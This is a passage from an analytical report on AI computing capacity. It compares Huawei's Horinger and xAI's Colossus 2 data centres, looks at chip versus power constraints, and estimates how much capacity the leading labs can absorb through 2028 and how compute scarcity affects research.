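| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Time from land clearing to this size | 34 months | 16 months |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. It has 5.6 times less power for its computers, and its chips need 2.5 times as much power for the same work. Multiplying the two gives the fourteenfold gap. If Huawei gave Horinger as much power as Colossus 2 and filled it with the same chips, it would still have only about 40% of the computing power. (Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make the difference in power larger and the difference in efficiency smaller.)

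Huawei also has too few chips to fill such a site. By the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, which would fill less than two-thirds of Colossus 2. Reported rack occupancy around Horinger is only about 76%, which is consistent with a chip shortage, although a lack of customers could also leave racks empty.

This comparison supports SemiAnalysis's argument that China is limited by chips rather than power. Even the top of the 90% range for Horinger, 141,000 H100-equivalents, is only 13% of Colossus 2, so the uncertainty in the estimate doesn't change the result. xAI had chips and money, and it made up for its lack of grid power by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, but Huawei has no comparable way to make up for a shortage of chips.

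But export controls caused much of Huawei's shortage. An American company can pay TSMC to build more fabs, while Huawei can't buy TSMC's advanced chips at any price. The comparison therefore shows that plentiful power can't replace chips, but not that chips will stay scarcer than power for American companies.

Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap. To do so, China would need to make many more chips, which could then run on power that American developers would struggle to find. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, the 2028 figures put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of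 Nvidia's. China's power advantage is therefore unlikely to matter much before the 2030s unless the country gets chips from elsewhere.

### Who gets the largest models first

The running example gives a rough idea of what the world's hardware can support. About 39 million H100-equivalents are working at the end of 2026. If a third of them serve users, as in 2025, they can serve this many people or agents at the same moment:

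| Model and task | End of 2026 | End of 2028, middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, short questions | 800 million | 3.3 billion |
| Kimi K2.6, agents that reuse 95% of their input | 57 million | 230 million |
| A model needing five times the hardware, short questions | 160 million | 670 million |
| A model needing five times the hardware, agents | 11 million | 47 million |

These numbers are probably too high, since many working chips are older than the GB200 and serve models less well. They also exclude changes in the models and further gains in efficiency. Still, the differences between the rows are large enough to be useful. Only a small part of the world's population is waiting for a chatbot's answer at any one moment, so there is enough hardware to give nearly everyone a good text assistant. But there isn't enough for every office worker to run several agents all day on the largest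 models.

The largest models will therefore go first to customers whose work earns enough to pay for many tokens. At present these are mostly companies that write software. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models while the largest ones serve the most productive work. A shortage mainly means a delay for everyday users, because small models have recently matched the scores of older, more expensive ones within a year or two.

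Location matters less, since a data centre can serve customers on another continent. But governments can still decide who gets the chips. CNAS argues that each chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. In March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Nvidia switched the TSMC capacity for those chips to making Rubin chips for American customers.

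### How much capacity the leading laboratories can take over

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The rest ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models and smaller companies' language models.

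The leading laboratories can therefore grow faster than the world's capacity for a while, by outbidding these other users. How long this can last follows from a simple relation:

New share = old share × (laboratory's growth ÷ world's growth)^years

Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity and quadruple their own each year. If the world's capacity triples each year, their share reaches about 80% within five years. If it grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach that share in three years, and if it doubles, in two.

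They are unlikely to reach 80% that quickly. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and need much of it for advertising, search and cloud customers. About a tenth of the world's total is in China. Many smaller users have leases that run for years. But some companies will give up capacity if the price is high enough. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Since xAI was willing to rent its machines to a direct rival, users with less at stake will probably sell capacity too.

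Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold half of the world's capacity by the end of 2028. In the middle case, their share would be 80 million H100-equivalents. If they quadrupled their computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, they now have about 13 million, a third of the world total. They can then grow about 2.5-fold a year in 2027 and 2028, faster than the world total but well below their usual fourfold growth. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the factories do.

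### Whether scarce computing power slows research

CNAS notes that a company short of hardware may cut its research. Research also needs more hardware as AI does more of the work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so either the growth will soon have to slow or machines will have to be moved from other work.

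Davidson notes that some improvements also show up only in large experiments. A laboratory short of hardware can test fewer of these improvements, however many good researchers it has.

A final training run now takes little of a large laboratory's capacity. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. One million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their stated 8-bit speed could perform that many in about 35 hours, so hardware is unlikely to have limited those runs directly. Most of the computing power used for research goes into experiments, and choosing experiments better can partly make up for having fewer machines. Epoch AI says laboratories could keep training new models even with a fixed amount of hardware, and it sees no reason to expect progress to stop if growth slows around 2029.

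A laboratory can also protect its research by limiting the computing power it uses to serve customers. Suppose it uses a third of its computing power for customers and two-thirds for research and training, and the total doubles in a year when the laboratory had hoped to quadruple it. Research can have 2.5 times as much computing power as before if serving stays at its old level, but gets no increase if serving quadruples.

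A company divides scarce hardware between serving customers and research according to whether it needs revenue now or a better model next year. Anthropic's $5 billion purchase of short-term capacity suggests that it couldn't easily take hardware from either use. A hardware shortage probably slows research less than proportionally, because laboratories can shift machines from serving to research and choose their experiments more carefully. It slows university researchers more, because they have no machines serving customers to reassign and can't outbid the companies.
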